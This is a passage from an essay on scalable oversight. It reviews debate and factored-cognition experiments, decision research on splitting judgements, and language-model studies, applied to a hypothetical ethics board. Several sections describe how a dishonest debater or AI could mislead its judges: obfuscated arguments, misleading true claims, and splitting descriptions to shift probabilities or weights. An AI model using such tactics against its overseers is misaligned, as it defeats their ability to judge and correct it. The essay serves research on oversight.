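| What the judges saw | Settings | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone (depth 0) | Fitted | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
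| Claim and quotes (depth 1) | Fitted | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Steps of the full tree (depth 2) | Fitted | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Steps of the full tree (depth 2) | 25th percentile, threshold 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Steps of the full tree (depth 2) | 50th percentile, threshold 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The best result at depth 2 is less impressive than its precision of 0.91 suggests. The method accepted only 11 claims, ten of them true, and rejected the other 14 true ones. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered precision to 0.83. The fitted settings used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent, so the most sceptical judge of each step in effect decided whether it passed. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time, and judgements made without evidence were right 55 per cent of the time after Ought fitted the settings to them. The full trees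 were right no more than 55 per cent of the time when the median judge decided and the threshold was 75 per cent.

There is still some sign that judges could find bad steps. When each step was given the 25th percentile of its judges' scores, nine of the false claims had at least one step below 25 per cent, compared with one of the true claims. But judges of the same step often disagreed widely, and they tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average above 50 per cent even when the claim was false.

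Requiring every step to pass also makes it easy to reject true claims, because errors add up over several steps. Splitting an argument further makes each step simpler but gives the argument more chances to fail. Ought could not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though some depth-2 judges saw more text.

Ought acknowledged other weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims, and each claim's writer also built its tree. Their instructions were to choose claims that a small tree could support well, so the claims stayed close to what the reviews said. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded the judgements of people who said it had affected them.

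### What the judges got wrong

Ought then went through the errors one by one, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. It counted nine false positives, which are false claims that the method accepted, and 12 false negatives, which are true claims that it rejected. (The precision and recall in the table imply eight false positives at this setting, not nine.)

In eight of the nine false positives, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. Eight, mostly the same ones, had at least one step that was too complicated. Of the nine, three involved ambiguous or figurative quotes, three had a main claim that may not have been false, and two had badly chosen rebuttals. Among the 12 false negatives, six had evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree, and five had a main claim whose truth was unclear. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees, such as vague or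 overly specific subclaims, contributed to eight of the 12.

In one false positive, judges were convinced by an argument with a missing step. The main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he stressed the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But he was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and none of the subclaims established that he was glad to see its politics spread. The opposing expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotes from the review, and quoting a review can't show what it leaves out.

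In this case, the judge of the combining step could have found the mistake by reading the plain English on the screen, because the four subclaims did not establish the main claim. Ought proposed letting the opposing expert make claims as well as give quotes, which would probably have helped here. The expert could have directed the judge to the mistake by writing that the reviewer never says he is glad about the politics.

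In another false positive, the quotes were misleading without their context. The claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists, and the review called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence for this was spread too widely through the review for a short quote to convey it. Ought describes such cases as ones where the claim is more than 60 per cent likely to be true given only the quote, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review. This fits Dancy's account of reasons, because the word "kids" normally supports the claim that people are young but doesn't in this review.

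Some of the false negatives came from reviews whose verdict was clear from a whole passage but not from any single sentence. One review describes a decent woman named Ruth who suffers a series of small cruelties. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, she gets stuck behind a truck belching black smoke, and a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of the new book she is enjoying. Each sentence describes a scene and gives little indication of whether the film is good, but anyone who reads the whole paragraph can tell that the reviewer admires it.

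This looks like an organic unity, and adding up approval scores for each sentence would probably miss it. But the paragraph is only about 750 characters long, and the difficulty arose because a judge checking a subclaim could see at most 200 characters of supporting quotes. If someone could read the whole paragraph and report that it sounds admiring, the rest of the tree could use that report. The example shows that parts can be too small, but not that the question can't be split. A distinction in the AI's ontology that applies only to a whole would be harder to handle this way, because no person could see the verdict by reading the relevant passage, however long it was.

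### Debates about physics

The team at OpenAI studied debate instead of full trees. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019, when it looked for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. People who knew physics debated puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track, a ball on a string and the like, in front of judges who knew little physics. Beth Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that debates were easier to stage than trees, because a tree with 30 questions needs 30 people who don't know the rest of the problem, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

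When debaters could write whatever they liked, a dishonest one could dodge questions and draw attention away from the weak parts of his case. Barnes and Christiano introduced a fixed format to prevent this. In each round the debaters stated their claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed claim became the topic of the next round. Whoever won the final round won the debate. But a dishonest debater could still make claims that were each true and together suggested something false, and his opponent could challenge only one of them. Each round therefore also included the question of which answer was better in light of everything both sides had said. This let the debaters dispute how the claims were combined, just as they could dispute any single claim.

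The researchers also found ways to deal with ambiguity. Judges decided which of two answers was better, rather than whether a statement was true, because people may disagree about whether a sentence like "The King of France is bald" is false or merely confused. If the wording of a puzzle was unclear, a "question-definer" who couldn't see the debate said what it meant. Cross-examination requires a saved copy of the debater. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer instead.

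The scoring also had to change, because debaters often had to state probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true. An honest debater says 98 per cent and a dishonest one says 99.99. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating the true probability. With a logarithmic rule, for example, each debater scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The honest debater then averages about −0.10 and the dishonest one about −0.18, because the dishonest debater scores so badly on the rare occasions when the claim is false.

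Finally, many of the online workers Barnes and Christiano hired as judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers started accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful judges who would still find the physics hard.

These changes didn't prevent obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying. In the examples they published, nothing at the early branches showed which half of the argument contained the mistake, and checking every claim seemed to be the only way to find it.

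Honest arguments were also long. Two published examples each had around 30 claims, with less than half of the tree written out. Another had more than 20 claims and had reached a bottom-level claim on only one branch. The person who wrote it admitted that the honest side would probably lose if the debate ended on one particular claim, because they hadn't thought about which encyclopaedia quotes could support it.

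Judges often needed 99 per cent confidence at the bottom of these trees because the debaters' probabilities were so close. In one tree, the largest disagreement was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent. If the honest debater says 99.9 per cent and the other says 96, a logarithmic rule favours the honest one only if the judge is more than about 98.9 per cent sure. Careful people with little knowledge of physics can rarely be that sure about the forces on an iceberg, so a judge who reports her doubts honestly may reward the wrong side.

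The evidence for these findings is informal. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what they had done, and they published example arguments but no figures for how often the honest side won. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the mistakes in these arguments, Barnes said they had not tested this systematically, so a better physicist might have found the mistakes.

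Barnes thought obfuscated arguments would also be a problem for iterated amplification. A tree of subquestions might include some that the AI doesn't know how to answer, and the AI's overseers couldn't always tell such a tree from a good one without going through all of it.

A later experiment had a better result on an easier task. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which one person argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. The test covered only one kind of task. The judges also followed the whole debate, so the experiment is better evidence about the value of an opponent than about whether people can judge isolated parts.

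### Judges who already had the concepts

None of these experiments tested what happens when judges lack a concept that the question depends on. Judges who hadn't read a film review still knew what it means for a critic to be glad, or for a statement to be political. They were missing information that a longer quote or a better rebuttal could have supplied, whereas the board can read everything the AI has written about K and still not understand K.

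The physics debates come closer, because the experts had concepts the judges lacked. An experienced physicist may distrust an argument because that way of setting up a problem usually gets messy, and Barnes recognised that such a reason is hard to justify to a judge in a debate. But the possible answers were in everyday terms, such as whether something speeds up, so the judges knew what it would mean for each one to be right. If the board asks whether K marks the limit of moral concern, its members know what moral concern is but not what K is, so they don't fully understand the answer they are supposed to assess.

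Better results would therefore not have shown that splitting works for superhuman concepts. Longer quotes, more practice or clearer claims could also fix several of the failures. The failure to notice missing evidence is more worrying for the board, because judges missed a gap they could have described in ordinary words, and a gap that can be described only with the AI's concepts should be harder to notice.

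### What small trees say about very large ones

In a 2022 essay that he presented as a deliberately one-sided rant, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that Ought's relay had failed as anyone who had worked in a company should have expected. He called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy" and said that real organisations already provide far more evidence about splitting than any experiment could. He had heard from a participant that progress in the relay mostly didn't accumulate, and that a puzzle was usually solved when one person ignored the notes and worked out all of it in a single turn. Goldhaber and Evans give at least one counterexample, a puzzle called Prize Strings, on which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

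Wentworth accepted that some problems split well. Production lines divide up manufacturing, and competitive markets divide up the supply of interchangeable products. But he objected that overseeing an AI requires people to split nearly every problem they meet, including the subproblems that earlier splits produce, and that a single subproblem they cannot split is enough to make the whole attempt fail.

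An engineer in the same discussion explained why splitting a problem can fail even in a good team. Ten people can design a more complex device than one person can, but only if they keep explaining things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would not manage to design the same device.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the relay's result did not surprise supporters of amplification either. Before anyone had played, he had predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than 250 hours of work, or about 1,500 ten-minute turns. He gave several reasons to expect better results from an AI system. Its workers would be copies of one model, with no rival ambitions. They could all use the same elaborate working methods, which someone would have to develop only once.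 And after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions per worker, the system would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰, which could use strategies that no human organisation has tried.

Wentworth found the point about shared working methods convincing, but said that people should then make it central to their proposals and test it on humans. The point about size did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and one could defend almost any idea by claiming that everything changes at some enormous scale. He also warned that if workers in a large tree pass upwards whatever strikes them as urgent or persuasive, the messages that reach the top may be the catchiest out of an enormous number, even if every worker is honest.

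Wei Dai, who also took part, argued that standard economic theory attributes most of the inefficiency in organisations to people's different interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had seen serious coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who shared the same goals. Another participant described housemates who trusted each other completely during the Covid pandemic but spent hours each week negotiating rules about risk, until they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the others a set price for it. They had needed an easy way to tell each other what a risk would cost. In a tree, the short messages between workers would have to carry the same information.

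Supporters of Ought also pointed out that it had deliberately chosen hard tasks, so success would have helped show that amplification could work, but failure would not show that it couldn't. Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, said its experiments had been small and had relied on people who knew the research, and that larger ones were necessary. But if failures in small trees are weak evidence about very large ones, human experiments can hardly count against the approach at all, and its supporters need some other evidence that it works. Ought later moved on to splitting up language models' reasoning about the quality of evidence in clinical trials.

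Wentworth's argument about a single unsplittable subproblem goes too far for questions with many independent lines of evidence, as there might be about the colonies' pain. It is much more convincing for the claim that colonies without K don't matter, which has no such independent evidence. Shah is optimistic because of the amount of labour and how well the workers cooperate, which would help if the claim were merely long or complicated. But adding workers doesn't help if they all have the board's concepts and none of them can learn K.

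## What research on human judgement shows about splitting evaluations

Decision researchers compared split questions with whole ones decades before Ought's experiments. Howard Raiffa, who helped found the field, wrote in 1968 that the field's spirit is to divide and conquer. The clearest tests of this idea ask people to estimate quantities, because researchers can look up the right answers.

### Estimating quantities

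Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton business school up to five questions about large numbers. About half the students answered each question directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, from which the researchers calculated an estimate. To find how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, for example, these students estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the packs each owner used, and the share of film that was colour.

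The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect estimate has an error ratio of 1, and an estimate ten times too high or too low has a ratio of 10. Splitting gave a significantly better median error ratio in nine of 13 comparisons and a worse one in only one. It helped most on the questions the students knew least about. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which the students could already estimate well. For pounds of tobacco produced, 64 per cent of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of split ones. On the hardest question, how many postcards schools had sent in for a radio contest, splitting reduced the median error ratio in one group from 831 to 148, a large improvement but still too inaccurate to be useful.

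MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting can also make estimates worse. They suspected that it helps mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, for which people have little intuition. (The 1975 paper gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.) They first reanalysed data from a 1988 study. On six questions with very large answers and wide disagreement among the estimators, splitting reduced the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

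They then ran a new experiment with 280 people and ten questions. These are the average error ratios (geometric means):

| Quantity | Asked whole | Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Large numbers** | | |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
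| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| **Small numbers** | | |
| Bank failures | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates of large numbers but only one of the four estimates of small ones. It reduced enormous errors, but only 9.0 per cent of split estimates came within 10 per cent of the truth, compared with 10.9 per cent of estimates made without splitting. People in both groups expected at least about a third of their answers to be that close.

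MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting to work well. The whole must be hard to estimate, the parts must be easier, and people's errors on the parts must not all go in the same direction. Suppose the answer is the product of two parts, and people typically misjudge each part by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If they always go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of four. Splitting helps only if a direct guess would be further off than the product. The question about the number of presidents failed the first condition, because people could estimate it well directly. The question about Argentine immigrants failed the second, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the whole.

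In these studies the researchers chose the parts. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students split two of the problems themselves. These students did worse on both problems than 11 others who were given the parts, although the differences were not statistically significant. HCH relies on people to find good subquestions, so it could lose some of the benefit of splitting.

Splitting also worked because the students knew something about the parts. They had no idea how much film Americans used, but they had met families and seen cameras. The board could use the same method to estimate how many colonies the drilling would destroy, but it has no similar knowledge of how much K matters. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend checking, before splitting an important question, whether people's estimates vary less for the parts and the recombined answer than for the whole. The board could try this, but the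 check would not reveal a misreading of K that all its members shared.

### Missing branches

An estimate of film sales requires only a few numbers, and their relevance is obvious. With an open-ended question, people may also have to notice that a part is missing. Engineers face this problem when they draw a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw this version, while others saw one with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every hundred starting failures belonged under each branch they saw.

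*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a study in which students estimated what share of cars' failures to start belonged under each branch of a tree of possible causes. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent under "all other problems" and 39 per cent under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only about 16 per cent there. They attributed most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the omissions. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged cars less likely to fail to start.

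Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that the tree is complete. The experiment mainly supported the first explanation, but the second also contributed in some cases.

The board's tree had a branch of this kind, which asked whether anything else about the colonies affects whether they matter. The fault-tree results suggest that the board's members would be too quick to answer no. They would probably do worse than the mechanics, who could have remembered the ignition system, because they never had the concepts that are missing from their tree. Even if they were warned that the list is incomplete, they would not know how much weight to give to what is missing.

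### Listing more possibilities raises their probability

The way a tree divides the causes it does include can also change people's answers. *Fault Trees* found that people thought a branch was more important when the tree showed it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore have different probabilities. When someone judges whether *A* rather than *B* is true, each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* is then

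P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Listing the possibilities that a description covers usually increases its support. "Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" reminds people of more ways to die than "a natural cause" does.

Suppose a board member compares "drilling will injure this colony" with "drilling will not injure it", and each has a support of 3, so she puts the probability of injury at 50 per cent. If the first description instead lists injury by crushing, heat and leaking chemicals, and each of these has a support of 2, its total support is 6. The probability of injury rises to 6/9, or 67 per cent, although she has learned nothing new about the drill. If only the second description were expanded like this, the probability of injury would fall to 33 per cent.

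Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that expanding a description raises its judged probability and that expanding the alternative lowers it. When people judged three or more exclusive possibilities separately, the probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. Participants might reasonably have taken a researcher's mention of a possibility as a sign that it was likely, so Tversky and Koehler also had people take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average percentages still added up to more than 100.

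The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies, so the board might do better to ask how many colonies out of a hundred the drilling would injure. A fixed correction would not remove the bias, because its size and even its direction vary. Support theory predicts that the probabilities people give to two exclusive possibilities add up to 100 per cent if one of them must be true. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100 per cent.

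These effects also let whoever writes the subquestions influence the answer. In debate, an AI that wanted to drill could list ten separate ways a colony might survive and describe the dangers in a single phrase. Every statement might be true, so an opponent would have no lie to expose. The opponent could reply by describing the dangers in more detail, but the board would need some other way to decide how finely to divide each side's case.

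### Weights that depend on the list

Judgements of importance have a similar problem. Decision analysts often help people choose by asking them to weight each attribute of the options. A person choosing a job might give 50 per cent of the weight to pay, 30 to interesting work and 20 to location. If she then divides pay into salary, bonus and pension, their weights should still add up to 50, because pay has not become more important to her.

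Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people gave an objective more total weight when the researchers divided it into more detailed attributes. This can happen when people spread weight too evenly over the items on a list. If the board weighs pain, K and scientific value equally, pain gets a third of the weight. If biologists then replace "pain" with withdrawal from heat, memory of injury and avoidance of further damage, and the members still weigh every item equally, those three items together get three fifths.

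This bias could easily work against an unfamiliar concept. Biologists know many ways to subdivide pain, but people who don't understand K would list it as a single item, and its share in this example would fall from a third to a fifth. The AI could reverse the effect by dividing K into twenty technical properties. With familiar attributes, people can at least compare the result with their settled priorities. Someone who finds that three fifths of her decision depends on the details of a pension can tell that something has gone wrong. The board has no settled view of K's importance, so it couldn't detect the error this way.

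### Are divided ratings better than whole ones?

Once people have chosen the weights, they can rate each option on one attribute at a time and let a formula combine the ratings. *Effects of decomposition level on the intrarater reliability of multiattribute alternative evaluation* (1992), a Virginia Tech thesis, identifies a main assumption behind this method, which is that it gives more reliable results than rating each option as a whole. Ratings are reliable in this sense if a person gives much the same ones when asked again.

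Statistics offers some reason to expect this. Suppose each rating contains a random error of typical size *σ*, whether it is a rating of the whole or of one attribute. If a formula averages *n* ratings, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is

*σ* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*).

Suppose people rate four attributes separately, each with an error of standard deviation *σ*, and the ratings are averaged with equal weights. The standard deviation of the average's error is half of *σ* if the errors are independent and 79 per cent of *σ* if their correlation is 0.5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging brings no gain. Random errors in the weights can also reduce the gain. In 1998 Morera and Budescu analysed the principle of divide and conquer in similar psychometric terms, which treat a rating as an imperfect measurement.

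But ratings can be reliable and still wrong. Adding them also assumes additive independence, which fails if K matters only in combination with something else.

Accuracy is much harder to test for values than for wheat. Researchers have often compared ratings combined from separate parts with the same person's ratings of whole options, and the two tend to agree fairly well. Splitting has not changed the decision when they agree, and when they differ, the comparison can't show which was wrong, since people split the question because they doubted their judgement of the whole.

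For some medical judgements, a later outcome can be used to compare the two methods. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Doctors rated particular features of each patient's biopsy and also judged the overall severity of the disease. A formula that combined the feature ratings predicted how long patients lived better than the overall judgements did, because the doctors could identify the relevant features but were bad at combining them.

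This is good evidence for letting people judge the parts and using a formula to combine their judgements. But Einhorn could fit the formula to records of how long patients had lived. The board has no records of which colonies matter, so it would have to choose the formula using the judgement that the formula is meant to replace.

### When different people answer different parts

Each of these studies combined answers from one person at a time. In a large tree, different people answer different parts, and their answers may not fit together even if each person is consistent. Suppose three members of the board act as judges and agree that colony 12 deserves protection because of K if and only if it has K and K makes a colony matter.

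| | Does colony 12 have K? | Does K make a colony matter? | Should K protect colony 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members accept each premise, but two of the three reject the conclusion that follows from them. The board would therefore protect the colony if it voted on the premises, but permit drilling if it voted directly on the conclusion. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and philosophers call its general form the discursive dilemma.

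Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule meeting three conditions can always give a group complete and consistent judgements on a set of statements that includes two premises and their conjunction. The rule must work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, count every member equally, and settle every statement in the same way, using only the members' opinions of that statement.

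Factored cognition avoids the inconsistency by deriving the conclusion from the answers to the parts instead of putting it to a vote. This can produce a conclusion that every judge rejects. For example, if a conclusion depends on three premises and each of three judges rejects a different one, each premise still passes by two votes to one, and the conclusion is accepted.

The result can also depend on which judge answers which question. If the board gives each of the two questions in the table to a different judge, there are six possible assignments, and three of them lead to protection. This is a realistic worry because Ought's judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

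Combining the parts may still be more accurate if each part has a true answer. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises reaches the right conclusion about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for voting on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the conclusion about 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for voting on the conclusion. By voting on the premises, the board would protect more of the colonies that deserve it, but also a few more that don't.

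The calculation assumes that all the judges understand the questions in the same way. For familiar concepts this is often nearly true, and people discover misunderstandings when they disagree about examples. Two nurses who define fever differently will soon disagree about a patient. But suppose one board member takes K to be whatever an instrument measures, while another, asked whether K matters, takes it to be complexity. The first correctly reports that colony 12 has K, and the second answers that K makes a colony matter. Together, their answers in the tree imply that colony 12 should be protected, although neither person has given a reason to protect it. Barnes and Christiano worried that a dishonest debater would change a word's meaning between branches, but here the meaning changes even though both people are honest, and neither sees the other's answer.

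## Experiments with language models supervised in parts

Ought's trees stayed small because people had to do every task in them. A language model can do thousands of such tasks, and people need to judge only a sample. Researchers have trained models this way since at least 2021 and now use a similar idea to grade them.

### Summaries of books the raters had not read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, usually taking three rounds to reach a single summary of the book.

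Paid raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, and later chose the better of two that it had written. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the summariser then learned to write summaries that this second model scored highly. The raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it in the tree, which made the work affordable. Reading a whole book took a rater more than 12 hours on average and writing a summary took over an hour more, together over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. Higher up the tree, the text below consisted of the model's earlier summaries, so a summary that repeated a mistake from them still counted as accurate.

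For the final test, raters did read the books, two for each of 40 popular titles from 2020, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. They scored the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree, because errors from every level ended up in them.

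Many of the summaries read like a list of events. The model often confused characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The model also mistook a request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. It was given only the passage in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, without the rest of the chapter, which makes his meaning clear.

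Wu and colleagues were more worried about information that is spread thinly over a whole book. Love or resentment between two characters may build up through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. A rater could correctly approve every chapter summary, and the summary of the whole book would still lack its main theme. Such a theme resembles a whole-level distinction, except that anyone who reads the book will notice it, and a person who knew the theme could add a question to each chapter about how the two characters feel about each other. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to divide up a book might avoid some of these problems, but perhaps not all.

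The combining steps were hard to supervise too. A model trained only on the first small branch of the tree did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. Raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so their judgements became less useful towards the top of the tree. People found all these faults because they could read the whole book and compare the summary with it.

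### Subquestions answered in isolation

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked whether splitting a question makes it easier to see how a model reached its answer. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written reasoning may have little to do with what determined the answer. Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

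- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step in one continuous text.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes subquestions and answers them, again in one text.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model writes subquestions, fresh copies of it answer each one without seeing the original question, and the model then answers the original question from their replies.

For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed. The two copies that answer don't need to know what the dates are for.

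Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used indirect tests. They planted a mistake in the reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer rarely changed, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning. They also cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to reach the same answer. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. If the model followed the suggestion without mentioning it, its stated reasoning was unfaithful.

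| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful on all three tests but lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. It was still two points more accurate than showing the model solved examples and having it answer without written reasoning. Answering the subquestions in isolation probably explains much of the gain in faithfulness, since a copy of the model that is never shown the user's suggestion can't be influenced by it. Isolation also caused some of the errors, because the model sometimes wrote subquestions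 that made no sense without the rest of the problem. These results come from one model and four sets of questions. Training a model to split questions well might reduce the loss of accuracy.

Splitting a task can also help when the task involves an evaluative concept. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues in which splitting hate speech detection into several subtasks greatly improved accuracy, including on unfamiliar kinds of data. This is some evidence against the view that evaluative concepts can't be broken into parts, although people already knew what hate speech was and could choose subtasks to suit it.

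A faithful tree would show the board which claims the AI's answer depends on, but not whether those claims are true. The tree could also be perfectly faithful without any person being able to follow it, because the copies that answer the subquestions share all the AI's concepts. One copy could ask another "Does colony 12 have K?" and get a correct answer.

### Checklists in place of verdicts

Developers often have no answer key for open-ended work such as legal advice. One solution is to replace the overall judgement with a rubric, a list of small items that a person or a model scores separately. An answer might earn a point for naming the right statute and lose one for citing a case that doesn't exist. Developers add the points and use the total as a grade or as the reward in training.

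In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scores with overall verdicts from the same group of 51 practising lawyers. For each of 30 realistic legal tasks, they had a language model write three answers of differing quality by telling it to show an excellent, good or intermediate degree of six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. On some tasks a lawyer scored the three answers with a rubric written by legal experts. On others the lawyer saw the answers two at a time and picked the better one.

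The lawyers' overall choices favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for rubric totals and 50 per cent for guessing. The gap widened when Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on each task and ranked the three levels. The rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubrics. Choosing also took less than half as long as using the rubrics.

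The information was lost in the scores for individual items. When Yang and colleagues compared two answers of different quality on a single item, the answers got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. In the remaining comparisons, the better answer usually scored higher, but this signal was too weak to give reliable totals. Experienced lawyers may recognise strategic judgement or persuasive force without being able to list what these qualities consist of, which would fit McDowell's claim that an evaluative concept need not follow any pattern an outsider can describe.

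The result may have less interesting explanations. The experts had written the rubrics before the study and for another purpose, so the items may not have measured the six qualities. The better answers also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer and estimated that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that held for all the comparisons, the lawyers would have picked the better answer only about 56 per cent of the time without help from length, little better than the rubrics. Yang and colleagues point out that length may be part of quality in law, since a careful answer covers more exceptions, but nobody had an independent measure of quality that could settle this.

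Other studies also found no general advantage for either method. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared AI graders' scores with people's. On one dataset, replacing a single overall rubric with separate parts reduced the rank correlation from 0.536 to 0.167 for one model and from 0.470 to 0.166 for another. On student essays, the results varied with the essay prompt. The study concludes that the complexity of what is judged and the way the parts are combined matter more than whether a rubric has parts. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on American law exams, an AI grader that used a rubric to compare pairs of answers did about as well as one that scored each answer against the rubric.

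That review also gives a reason to keep rubrics, which is that an overall preference ranks one answer above another without showing why, and a student (or a board) may be entitled to reasons. But a rubric can hide disagreement. In a Thai bar-exam study that the review describes, the grading rules left a point open and three examiners split over it. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none matched the minority's, although it was defensible. If the ethics board were similarly divided over K, a set of AI graders might give consistent scores that hid the division.

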